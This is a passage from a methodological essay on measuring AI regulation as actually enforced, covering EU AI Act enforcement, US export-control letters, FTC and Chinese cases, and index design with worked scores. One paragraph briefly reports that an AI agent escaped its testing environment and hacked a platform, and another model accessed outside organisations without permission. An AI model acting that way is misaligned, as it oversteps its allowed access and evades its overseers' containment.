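Suppose list A has 20 events from securities filings and company statements, list B has 15 from press reports, and 10 events are on both. List A includes 10 of the 15 events on list B, or two-thirds. If it also includes two-thirds of all events, the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 25 different events (20 + 15 − 10), so about five are missing from both.

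Small counts make this estimate imprecise. A common correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives (21 × 16 / 11) − 1, or 29.5. The standard error is about 3.4, so a rough 95 percent range runs from 25, the number of events already known, to 36. Matching errors also affect the estimate. If the researcher misses that one event appears on both lists under different dates, the overlap falls to nine and the first formula gives 33.

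The method fails when both lists draw on the same press reports. The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect an event's chance of being on the other. But a company may comment on a letter only because a reporter already has it, and reporters often learn of a letter from the company's own statement, as many did on June 12. Suppose this raises the overlap from 10 to 14. The estimated total becomes 20 × 15 / 14, or 21.4, compared with 21 known events. The researcher would conclude that the record was almost complete, even if the government had sent 60 letters and nobody had leaked the other 39.

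Deleting the copied entries doesn't solve the problem, because a reporter might have found the same letter without the company's help. A better second list would come from records that don't depend on the press, such as court filings or documents that Congress releases. Even then, a letter to a small private company may have little chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate will usually be too low. BIS could settle the matter by telling Congress how many is-informed letters it sends each year, without naming any company.

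### Whether an 18-day order should count

One objection to including the Anthropic letter is that an order to one company for 18 days is weak evidence of how strictly a country regulates AI. Anthropic's other models stayed available, no other developer is publicly known to have received such a letter that month, and the executive order still made review voluntary. An index that rose sharply because of this event would be misleading.

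An index should weight the event by its length and the share of the market it affected. Suppose the two models would have made up 10 percent of the industry's sales (an invented figure). Over a full year, the 18-day order would have affected 0.10 × 18 / 365, or about 0.5 percent of sales. In June alone, it would have affected 0.10 × 18 / 30, or 6 percent. The event should therefore barely move a yearly index but show up clearly in a monthly one.

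Leaving unpublished orders out altogether would be a worse mistake. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that, as of July, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A measure based on published listings would have shown the least export control activity in years during the same months that BIS forced two leading models off the market.

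The weighted figure still leaves out the order's effect on other companies. Law firms told their clients to prepare for similar orders, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. This advice is evidence that lawyers saw a risk, but not that any company changed its product. Researchers should therefore add a separate yes-or-no field that records whether the government has used a given power and stays "yes" after June 30. They should raise the score for other companies only if they find evidence that those companies delayed a release, screened users or changed a model because of the order.

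## Measuring enforcement and implementation

In June 2026, one letter threatening penalties led Anthropic to switch off two models. A law that binds thousands of companies can have less effect. Its main duties may not have taken effect yet, or the agency in charge may lack the staff or legal power to investigate. Companies may believe the law doesn't cover them, or find that paying the fine costs less than complying. Officials may also choose not to apply a rule, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule. To measure regulation in practice, researchers need evidence of what officials did with a rule and how companies responded.

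### Permit times by the rules and in practice

The clearest precedent comes from the World Bank's Doing Business project, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, until the Bank ended the project in 2021. In each country, a few lawyers or accountants estimated how long a standard firm in the largest city would need for a procedure, such as getting a construction permit, if it followed the rules as written. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys asked managers how long the same kinds of procedure had taken them. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the two sources for more than 100 countries.

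| Procedure | Days by the rules | Days firms reported |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit, all countries (2010 paper) | 210 (median) | 59 (mean) |
| Construction permit, all countries (2015 article) | 177 (median) | 30 |
| Construction permit, India, 2014 | About 180 | 33 on average, from 1 to 365 |
| Starting a business or getting an operating license, Ecuador | 65 | 1 for the fastest tenth of firms, 60 for the slowest tenth |

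The figures for the 2015 article come from *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary by the policy research group LIRNEasia. The figures for India come from *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019).

Stricter rules also affected some firms far more than others. Between countries where the rules implied 77 days for a construction permit and those where they implied 601, the predicted wait rose by only 2.7 days for a fast-moving firm (the 25th percentile) but by 130 days for a slow one (the 90th percentile). When a country cut its official number of days, firms were as likely to report longer waits as shorter ones.

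*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) concludes that strict rules with weak enforcement mostly create room for "deals" between firms and officials. Kar and colleagues found that in countries with very weak administrations, stricter rules went with more firms getting their permits within 15 days, which suggests that officials had stopped applying the rules. Most firms reported quick permits both in Malaysia, which has a capable government, and in Sudan, which does not. A short wait can therefore mean either that the office is efficient or that it checks nothing.

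The surveys record waiting times only for firms that got a permit, so a firm that gave up after a year isn't counted in the average. Even so, the World Bank's *About Doing Business* concedes that its own measures may not reflect what firms experience and that surveys can do this better. For AI, this means asking developers, including those who gave up, how long they waited for a license or registration, and publishing the spread of answers along with the average.

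### Six indicators

Few surveys of AI companies include such questions, so researchers have to rely mostly on what agencies do. The table lists six indicators and a common error with each.

| Indicator | What to record | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | Filled posts and money assigned to applying AI rules | Counting staff who write guidance or promote the industry |
| Investigations opened | Each formal request, inspection or inquiry, with its date and target | Counting one questionnaire to 30 firms as 30 investigations in one country and as one in another |
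| Cases closed | The outcome, including "no violation found" | Leaving out later reversals |
| Penalties | The amount imposed, and the amount left after appeal | Treating a ban without a fine as zero |
| Time from rule to first case | Days since publication, since the duty began and since the agency got its powers | Dropping rules that have no case yet |
| Products withdrawn | The product, the place, and the start and end dates | Including products that companies withdrew for commercial reasons |

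Leaving out rules that have had no enforcement cases makes enforcement look faster than it is. Suppose a country has five AI rules. Agencies brought the first case under three of them after 100, 200 and 300 days, and have brought none under the other two in 900 days. The median for the three rules with cases is 200 days. The median for all five is 300 days, because the other two rank last no matter when their first cases come. Researchers should record those two as "more than 900 days" rather than leave the field blank.

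### The EU AI Act at the end of 2026

The AI Act took effect in stages, and lawmakers postponed some of the later ones. The dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| Part of the act | Applies from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | In force |
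| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Labels for chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2, 2026, with four more months for some older systems | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | December 2, 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 | Postponed |
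| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Postponed |

The postponed duties cover much of what the act requires of ordinary employers and lenders, so a dataset that gave the whole law one start date would be badly wrong. Lawmakers delayed these duties partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time. The research service says Parliament and the Council both passed the amendments on May 29, 2026, while Raposo puts Parliament's vote in June, so a coder should take the date from the EU's Official Journal.

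National governments were also late in naming their authorities, which each member state had to do by August 2, 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In June, artificialintelligenceact.eu reported that nine countries had named both required types of authority, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none. These counts measure different things, so they don't show that one more country complied between March and June. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* describes a database of national authorities that researchers can use as a starting point for following each country. They should record whether each authority has been named and whether it has money and staff.

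The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depended on the 2027 budget. Counting all 145 staff would overstate enforcement capacity about fourfold if only the compliance team handled cases, and about twofold if the safety team did too.

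The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers. That was 22 days after the office got its powers, 387 days after the duties began and 773 days after the EU published the act. The office looks prompt by the first count, but companies had the published law for more than two years before they received a formal request. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests but dates them to September 1. The August date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also places the requests in August.

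The office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations without permission. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the office acted because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts that the act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed afterward. A coder has to decide whether to count these requests as one investigation per company or several.

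On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, civil society groups were still urging the Commission to move from requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. The record so far supports coding enforcement as "information requested", well short of full enforcement.

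A lack of fines in these first months is little evidence of weak enforcement, though, because fines can come years after a violation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the office five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a violation from late 2026 could lead to a fine as late as 2036.

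### Data-protection cases against chatbots

European regulators used privacy law to act against chatbots well before the AI Act. Sun (2026), in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*, finds that privacy regulators are the most active enforcers on AI worldwide. Sun's tracker has 1,825 entries on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity, compared with about 240 on copyright. The larger figure includes laws and guidance as well as cases, so it measures regulatory activity rather than the number of companies punished.

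In Italy, the measured level of enforcement depends on the choice of indicator. The country's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, 120 days after the chatbot's launch. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. The authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the substance.

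A dataset of penalties built in 2025 would show 15 million euros for Italy, while one built in late 2026 would show nothing. Neither would include the suspension, which had the clearest effect on the product. Penalties also arrive late. The same authority restricted Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023 but didn't announce a fine for its maker until 2025.

Searching for cases under only one type of law can miss action taken under another. In January 2026, people used X's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes, including images of minors. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, decided that Grok's developer, xAI, fell outside its jurisdiction because the chatbot doesn't connect users with one another. Privacy regulators in Ireland, Britain and Canada then opened inquiries into X. A search for only online safety cases against xAI would have missed the British privacy inquiry.

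### Registrations and campaigns in China

China has a kind of data that the EU and the United States mostly lack, because it controls public chatbots before launch. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to draw at least 1,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of the model's answers are acceptable.

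The regulator publishes lists of registered services. It reported 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and officials put the total at more than 700 by the end of 2025. By the end of 2024, local offices had also recorded 105 applications that run on models other companies had already registered, so adding the 105 to the 302 would count some models more than once.

A rising number of registrations could mean that the regulator is checking more services, that companies are launching more of them, or that approval has become easier. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how many applications were made, refused and withdrawn, and how long each one took. The lists include none of this. Interviews with developers could supply some of it, as the Enterprise Surveys did for construction permits.

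Researchers can still use the lists to test compliance directly. A researcher could look up each of the 200 most popular chatbot apps in Chinese app stores. If, say, 30 were missing, up to 15 percent might be operating without registration. The researcher would then have to check those 30 by hand, since some might run on a registered model or appear under another company's name. Services for a company's internal use wouldn't belong in the sample because they don't need to register.

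China also enforces its rules through campaigns, in which officials concentrate on one problem for a few months. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against misuse of AI. In June, it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of illegal content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts.

These numbers are far larger than the EU's 30-odd letters, but the regulator didn't publish a list of the 3,500 products, and its phrase for "dealt with" can cover anything from a warning to removal. Officials also have a reason to report large totals from their own campaigns. Researchers should treat the figures as an upper limit on products withdrawn, then find a sample of named apps and check which disappeared from app stores and for how long. They also shouldn't multiply a campaign's monthly total by 12, because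 activity may fall sharply when the campaign ends.

### Federal Trade Commission and state cases

The United States has no general AI law, so most enforcement cases rely on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mainly uses its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024, it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Three others were against schemes that used AI as a selling point and promised buyers easy income from online stores.

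Those three cases were about false advertising, and would have been much the same if the sellers had promised "smart software". A dataset therefore needs a field recording whether the agency objected to how the AI system worked, to claims about it, or to something else. Without this field, the dataset would overstate how much the FTC polices AI systems.

In the fifth case, the FTC accused Rytr, a writing tool, of letting users generate fake reviews, and settled with the company on an order that barred it from selling such a service. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A count of cases by the year they began would still show five for 2024, but a better dataset would also record the removal of this order in 2025.

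Fines are an equally poor guide to severity. In December 2023, the FTC barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years but did not fine it. DoNotPay paid money but could keep operating. Ranking the two cases by the amount paid would make DoNotPay's look more serious.

The FTC also collects information without accusing companies of breaking the law. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. A comparison with the EU should group these orders with the AI Office's requests for information and count the FTC's lawsuits separately.

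State attorneys general use general laws in a similar way. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarizes patients' records for hospitals, over the company's claims about the AI's accuracy. The company paid no fine. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over the risk that its automated lending model discriminated against some applicants. In 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over the Grok images.

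None of these actions needed a new AI statute, so a tracker of state AI laws would miss them. Researchers have to search attorneys general's press releases and court records for mentions of AI products. The time from rule to first case is meaningless for the existing laws used in these actions, since the FTC's basic statute dates from 1914. The time from a product's launch to the first action against it is a better measure, and it works equally well for Italy's case against ChatGPT.

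### Audits of agencies' own AI duties

Many US rules on AI place duties on government agencies rather than companies, so measuring their implementation means checking whether agencies complied. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University carried out the first systematic audit in 2022. They split one statute and two executive orders into 45 requirements and searched public sources for evidence that agencies had completed each one. They could verify completion of fewer than 40 percent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some known to use machine learning, had not published a required inventory of their AI uses.

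An agency may finish a task without announcing it, so "could not verify" doesn't mean "not done". This is less of a problem for GAO, because it can ask agencies for internal documents. In December 2023, it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that only five had given complete information about each use. An audit that checked only whether an inventory existed would have missed the gaps in the other 15. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

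In September 2024, GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the requirements it selected from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. These covered management and hiring, and were a small part of the order. The result is much better than Stanford's, but it doesn't show that implementation improved, because the two audits tested different duties with different access to evidence. Measuring a trend fairly would require using the same method each time, on all current requirements or a random sample of them.

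GAO's 2025 inventory of 94 requirements would be a convenient place to start. For each one, an auditor could record whether the agency finished on time, finished late, says it finished but has published nothing, or missed the deadline and has not finished. A fifth code, "no evidence found", would mark cases where the auditor couldn't find out what the agency did.

### Why case counts mislead

The number of cases an agency brings depends on three things:

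cases = companies covered × share that break the rule × share of violators the agency catches

The table gives three invented countries that each bring ten cases a year.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share that break the rule | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of violators caught | 50% | 2% | 100% |
| Cases | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cases per 100 companies | 1 | 1 | 50 |

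Dividing by the number of companies distinguishes Country C from A and B, but A and B still look identical. Almost all companies in A comply, while half the companies in B break the rule and nearly all the violators go unpunished.

Random checks can distinguish A from B. If inspectors choose 100 companies at random in each country, they should find about two violators in A and 50 in B. Even when a random sample of *n* companies contains no violators, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 percent range). For example, if 30 randomly chosen companies all comply, the violation rate could still be nearly 10 percent. If a rule covers only 20 companies, as may be the case for rules on the most powerful AI models, inspectors can check them all.

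Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to publish a yearly bias audit and tell applicants about the tool. The city agency in charge received two complaints in the first two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Auditors from the state comptroller's office examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

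For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, a judgment the law largely leaves to employers. The researchers therefore could not determine how many of the employers the law covered or calculate a violation rate.

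The EU has a similar difficulty with its strictest rules for general-purpose models. According to the open letter that Uuk summarizes, these duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, a company that understates its computing power could be missing from both the count of companies covered and the count of cases, which would make the enforcement rate look better.

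## Combining the measures into one index

License conditions, contract terms, staff numbers and penalties are measured in different units, so a researcher can't add them up directly. To say whether the United States regulated AI more tightly in 2026 than in 2025, the researcher has to convert them to a common scale and decide how much weight to give each one. The result is an index, a single score that combines the weighted indicators.

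Index builders often follow a ten-step checklist from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The steps include choosing indicators, filling in missing values, converting everything to one scale, weighting, combining, and testing how much the result changes under different choices. Rost (2026) used the checklist in *The Sentience Readiness Index* to rate how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility of conscious AI. Even if these steps are done carefully, an index won't measure regulation in practice if its indicators record only documents.

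### What the country indices measure

The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts country indices into two groups, one on AI development and adoption and the other on governance and responsibility, with a few that cover both. An index in either group can give a high score to a government that barely constrains AI companies.

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index is in the first group. Its 2025 edition rates 195 countries on 69 indicators in six areas, including policy capacity, AI infrastructure and the public sector's use of AI. It measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, so a strict rule for companies has little effect on the score. The 2025 edition introduced a new method, so a country's score may have changed for that reason alone.

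The OECD (2026) published its own index in February, combining national AI capabilities with progress on the OECD's AI Recommendation, a set of principles for governments. A country could therefore score higher by building up its AI industry without changing any rules.

The AI Governance International Evaluation (AGILE) Index comes from Chinese research institutions and covers more than 40 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). Its first edition, in 2024, had four parts: a country's level of AI development, its governance environment, its governance instruments, and the effectiveness of those instruments. Its guiding principle was that governance should match development. The World Economic Forum reports that many middle-income countries in the index have stated policies but don't enforce them.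 That finding is about practice, but only the fourth part of the index covers how well governance works.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is arguably the best measure of practice. According to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*, the first edition already scored government frameworks separately from government actions. The second edition covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. A local expert in each country collected the evidence, including whether anyone had carried out the written policies. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports evidence of implementation in 55 percent of the cases with an active framework, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South.

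The index accepts a budget, a training program or a consultation as evidence of implementation, as well as an oversight body, so a ministry could count as implementing a policy without ever checking a company. The index also measures respect for human rights, and one of its three pillars is civil society engagement. The United States scores 53.34 out of 100, the Kyrgyz Republic 51.64 and China 43.58, although China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. That ranking may be right for responsible AI, but it would be a poor guide to how tightly governments constrain developers.

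*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to measuring regulation, though only regulation on paper. It proposes scoring all the official instruments a country had adopted by a cutoff date, including strategies, guidance and budgets. Evaluators answer detailed questions with a score from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cite the provision behind each answer. The questions are grouped into 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and socioeconomic impact.

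total = sum over all questions of (category weight × criterion weight × question weight × score)

By default, each category has a weight of 20 percent. The criteria in a category share its weight equally, and the questions under a criterion share that criterion's weight equally. Legal force is one of at least four questions under one of the six feasibility criteria, so its share of the total is at most 0.20 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 0.8 percent. In an example, Prabhakar and colleagues give the EU's AI Act a 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. If Singapore made its framework as binding as the EU's act, the higher score on that question would add at most 0.025 points to its total, which is between 1 and 5.

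A fifth of the total score is for supporting innovation, economic growth and similar aims, so a country could raise its score with a subsidy. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that the total doesn't estimate enforcement, and they advise starting from the category scores. Their framework is useful for comparing what governments have promised in detail.

### Two designs from other fields

During the pandemic, researchers at Oxford University tracked government restrictions in more than 180 countries. They coded each type of restriction by level. For schools, the levels ran from 0 (no measures) through 1 (closure recommended) and 2 (some schools must close) to 3 (all schools must close). They then converted each level to a score from 0 to 100:

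indicator score = 100 × (level − 0.5 × regional) / highest level

"Regional" is 1 if the policy applied to only part of the country and 0 if it applied everywhere. A level of zero always scores zero. The COVID-19 stringency index was the plain average of nine such scores, including the scores for workplaces, public events, travel and public information campaigns.

| School policy | Level | Regional | Score |
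|---|---|---|---|
| Government recommends closing schools nationwide | 1 | 0 | 33.3 |
| All schools in one region must close | 3 | 1 | 83.3 |
| All schools in the country must close | 3 | 0 | 100 |

Because the levels and the formula were public, anyone could recalculate the index with different weights. But the correction for regional policies is always half a level, whether the region has one town or half the population. If an AI index used the same correction, an order to one small developer would score almost as high as an order to the whole industry. The formula also treats each step between levels as equally large and gives an information campaign as much weight as an order to stay home. The index recorded government policies, so it could stay high while people ignored them.

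Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, chose their weights by severity. They scored 409 laws and policies on online misinformation, including some drafts. Each topic covered, such as elections or public health, adds 1 point. The power to order corrections also adds 1, the power to remove content 2, fines 3 and imprisonment 5. The maximum score is 20, with up to 9 points for topics and 11 for powers.

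The average score was 12.0 in the Asia-Pacific group of countries, 10.3 in the African group and 6.5 in the group of Western European and similar countries. To test whether this pattern depended on the weights, Abbas and colleagues counted every item as 1 and recalculated the averages. The Asia-Pacific and African groups still had the highest averages, and the Western European group still had the lowest.

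This test supports the regional comparison, but the ranking of individual laws can change with the weights. Suppose two laws cover the same two topics, but one allows imprisonment and the other allows corrections and removals. With the severity weights, the first scores 7 and the second 5. With equal weights, the first scores 3 and the second 4. Abbas and colleagues therefore caution that other weights may change the scores of individual jurisdictions.

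Their index also counts powers that officials rarely use. Singapore's law on online falsehoods gets points for fines and imprisonment. By July 2026, officials had used the law in 92 cases and issued 146 correction directions, most of which only required the recipient to post a notice.

### Scoring five US measures

An index of regulation in practice can start by giving each instrument five scores. The table shows one possible set of scales.

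| Factor | Scale |
|---|---|
| Direction | +1 if it tightens what officials had been applying, −1 if it loosens it |
| Binding force | 1 for a legal penalty; 0.5 for loss of a contract; 0.2 for guidance; 0 if ignoring it costs nothing |
| Application | 1 if officials apply it fully; 0.5 if in part; 0 if not at all |
| Market exposed | Share of the industry's sales that it covers |
| Time | Days in force / days in the period |

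The researcher multiplies the five and adds up the results:

points = 100 × direction × force × application × market exposed × time

total = sum of the points for all instruments

An instrument scores 100 only if it carries a legal penalty, officials apply it fully, and it covers every sale in the industry for the whole period.

The next table applies the formula to five federal measures for the 704 days from January 1, 2025 to December 5, 2026. Industry here means American AI chipmakers and model developers together. The dates are real, but the force scores, application scores, and market shares are the author's illustrative values.

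| Measure | Direction | Force | Application | Market | Days | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, worldwide license requirement | +1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 673 | 0 |
| Letter requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 606 | 2.15 |
| Case-by-case review for the H200 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 325 | −2.31 |
| Letter requiring licenses for Anthropic's models | +1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 18 | 0.26 |
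| "Unbiased AI" purchasing terms | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 270 | 0.19 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.29 |

The H20 letter, for example, scores 100 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 606/704, or 2.15. Its application score is 0.5 because officials began granting some licenses in August 2025. The H200 rule also gets 0.5, because exporters still need a license and Nvidia assumes no data center sales in China in its forecast. The Diffusion Rule gets zero because BIS never enforced it. The purchasing terms get 0.5 because many older contracts may not contain them yet.

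A count of federal statutes would include none of the five measures, since Congress didn't pass any of them. A count of Federal Register rules would include two: the Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, and the H200 rule, which loosened a control. Adding state laws would raise the total, because Stanford HAI reports that states passed a record number of AI bills in 2025 while federal policy moved toward deregulation.

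### Changing the weights

The total of 0.29 depends on many choices, and a researcher should also publish the totals that other choices give. The table scores the same five measures by two other methods. In the third column, force and application are set to 1 for every measure, so an unenforced rule gets the same credit as an enforced one. In the fourth, each score is the average of force, application, market and time, and is negative if the measure loosens regulation.

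| Measure | Original | Force and application set to 1 | Average instead of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 0 | 19.12 | 53.9 |
| H20 letter | 2.15 | 4.30 | 60.3 |
| H200 rule | −2.31 | −4.62 | −51.5 |
| Letter to Anthropic | 0.26 | 0.26 | 53.1 |
| Purchasing terms | 0.19 | 0.77 | 35.1 |
| Total | 0.29 | 19.83 | 150.9 |

In the third column, the Diffusion Rule accounts for nearly all of the total. The choice of application score therefore matters more than any other choice in this example.

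The total also depends on the market share estimates. If the H200 rule covered 12 percent of the industry's sales instead of 10, its score would be −2.77 and the total would fall from 0.29 to −0.17, changing a slight tightening into a slight loosening. A total of 0.29 is safe to read only as a sign that the five measures roughly offset each other.

The length of the period matters most for short orders, such as the letter to Anthropic. For June 2026 alone, the H20 letter scores 2.5, the H200 rule −5, the letter to Anthropic 6 and the purchasing terms 0.5, for a total of 4.

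### Multiplying or adding

The main argument for multiplying the four scores is that a constraint that nobody applies, or that covers no sales, then scores zero however strict its text is. Averaging the scores, as in the fourth column, gives the Diffusion Rule 53.9 points, slightly more than the letter that took two models off the market. The rule's high scores for legal force and days in force make up for its zero for application.

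Multiplying the factors compounds errors, so if a coder sets four of them 20 percent too high, the result is about twice what it should be (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07). A zero for any factor also makes the result zero, even if the rule had real effects. For example, exporters had four months to prepare for the Diffusion Rule before BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some may have spent money on compliance or delayed a sale. A researcher who finds evidence of this could give the rule a small application score for those months.

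Adding scores across instruments can also count the same sales twice. If two license requirements each block the same 10 percent of sales for the whole period, they score 20 points together, although companies lose those sales only once. Oxford's COVID-19 tracker avoided this problem by recording only the strictest policy for each type of restriction. An AI index could record only the strictest policy in each market, such as chips for China.

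### Opposite moves and missing scores

A net score can be close to zero because little happened or because large changes cancelled out. In the example, the tightening measures add up to 2.60 points and the loosening one to −2.31, for a net score of 0.29. A government that did nothing for two years would have almost the same score, zero. Researchers should therefore publish the tightening and loosening totals separately. Their combined size, 4.91 points here, shows how much regulation changed in total.

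Missing scores are a harder problem because it is often unknown whether or how an instrument is applied. The AGILE Index estimates missing values from past trends and related indicators. Oxford's tracker counted a missing indicator as zero. Prabhakar and colleagues mark a question "not scorable" if the search can't answer it, leave it out of the average, and report the share of questions scored.

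Leaving out an unanswered question can raise a score. If three answers are 5, 5 and 2 and the fourth is unknown, the average is 4, but if the missing answer is really a 1, the true average is 3.25. In an index of instruments, leaving out a row has the same effect as scoring it zero. Calculating the total with both the lowest and highest possible values is more honest. If nobody knew how BIS had applied the H20 letter, its score could be anywhere from 0 to 4.30 and the total anywhere from −1.86 to 2.44, so the researcher could say only that the direction of the change was unclear.

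Secret rules are the most serious kind of missing data, because the researcher doesn't know that a row is missing. The H20 letter and the letter to Anthropic account for 93 percent of the tightening in the example. If the companies had not disclosed them, the total would be −2.12, and the United States would appear to have clearly loosened its regulation of AI.

The same formula would therefore underrate a government whose companies are afraid to reveal its orders. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a score based on documents can similarly underrate informal guidance that strongly shapes conduct, as well as institutions that work well without detailed published rules. Interviews with companies and estimates of unpublished orders based on overlapping lists can each fill part of the gap. If researchers can't observe a channel at all, such as refused registrations in China, they should score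 the country on the other channels but give it no total. Prabhakar and colleagues use the same rule for categories.

### Publishing the channel scores

The table sorts the five measures by channel.

| Channel | Tightening | Loosening | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | 2.15 | −2.31 | −0.16 |
| Orders restricting models | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Government purchasing | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
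| Total | 2.60 | −2.31 | 0.29 |

No company faces all the rules in the total. Chipmakers mostly face those in the first row, model developers those in the second, and software firms that sell to agencies those in the third. A forecaster who wants to know whether the next large model will reach the public on time would learn almost nothing from 0.29, because chip rules dominate both sides of the sum. The second row is much more relevant to that question.

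The total is still useful in some cases. An economist comparing regulation with investment across 30 countries needs a single number, and a total from a published formula is better than an informal impression. A total can also make it harder for an advocate to quote only the channel that supports a claim. These are reasons to publish the total next to the channel scores, with the instruments and their individual scores in a downloadable file so that anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it.

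Researchers should also fix the weights before scoring any country. Otherwise they may adjust them, even without meaning to, until the ranking looks right. Prabhakar and colleagues let researchers use their own weights only if they justify the choice in advance and also report the result under the default weights.

### Checking the index against outside evidence

Two people should score the same instruments independently before anyone compares the index with anything else. Giving the H20 letter 1 for application instead of 0.5 would raise the total from 0.29 to 2.44. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend measuring agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between 2 and 5 more than one between 4 and 5. They also recommend keeping the original scores on file after the evaluators settle their differences.

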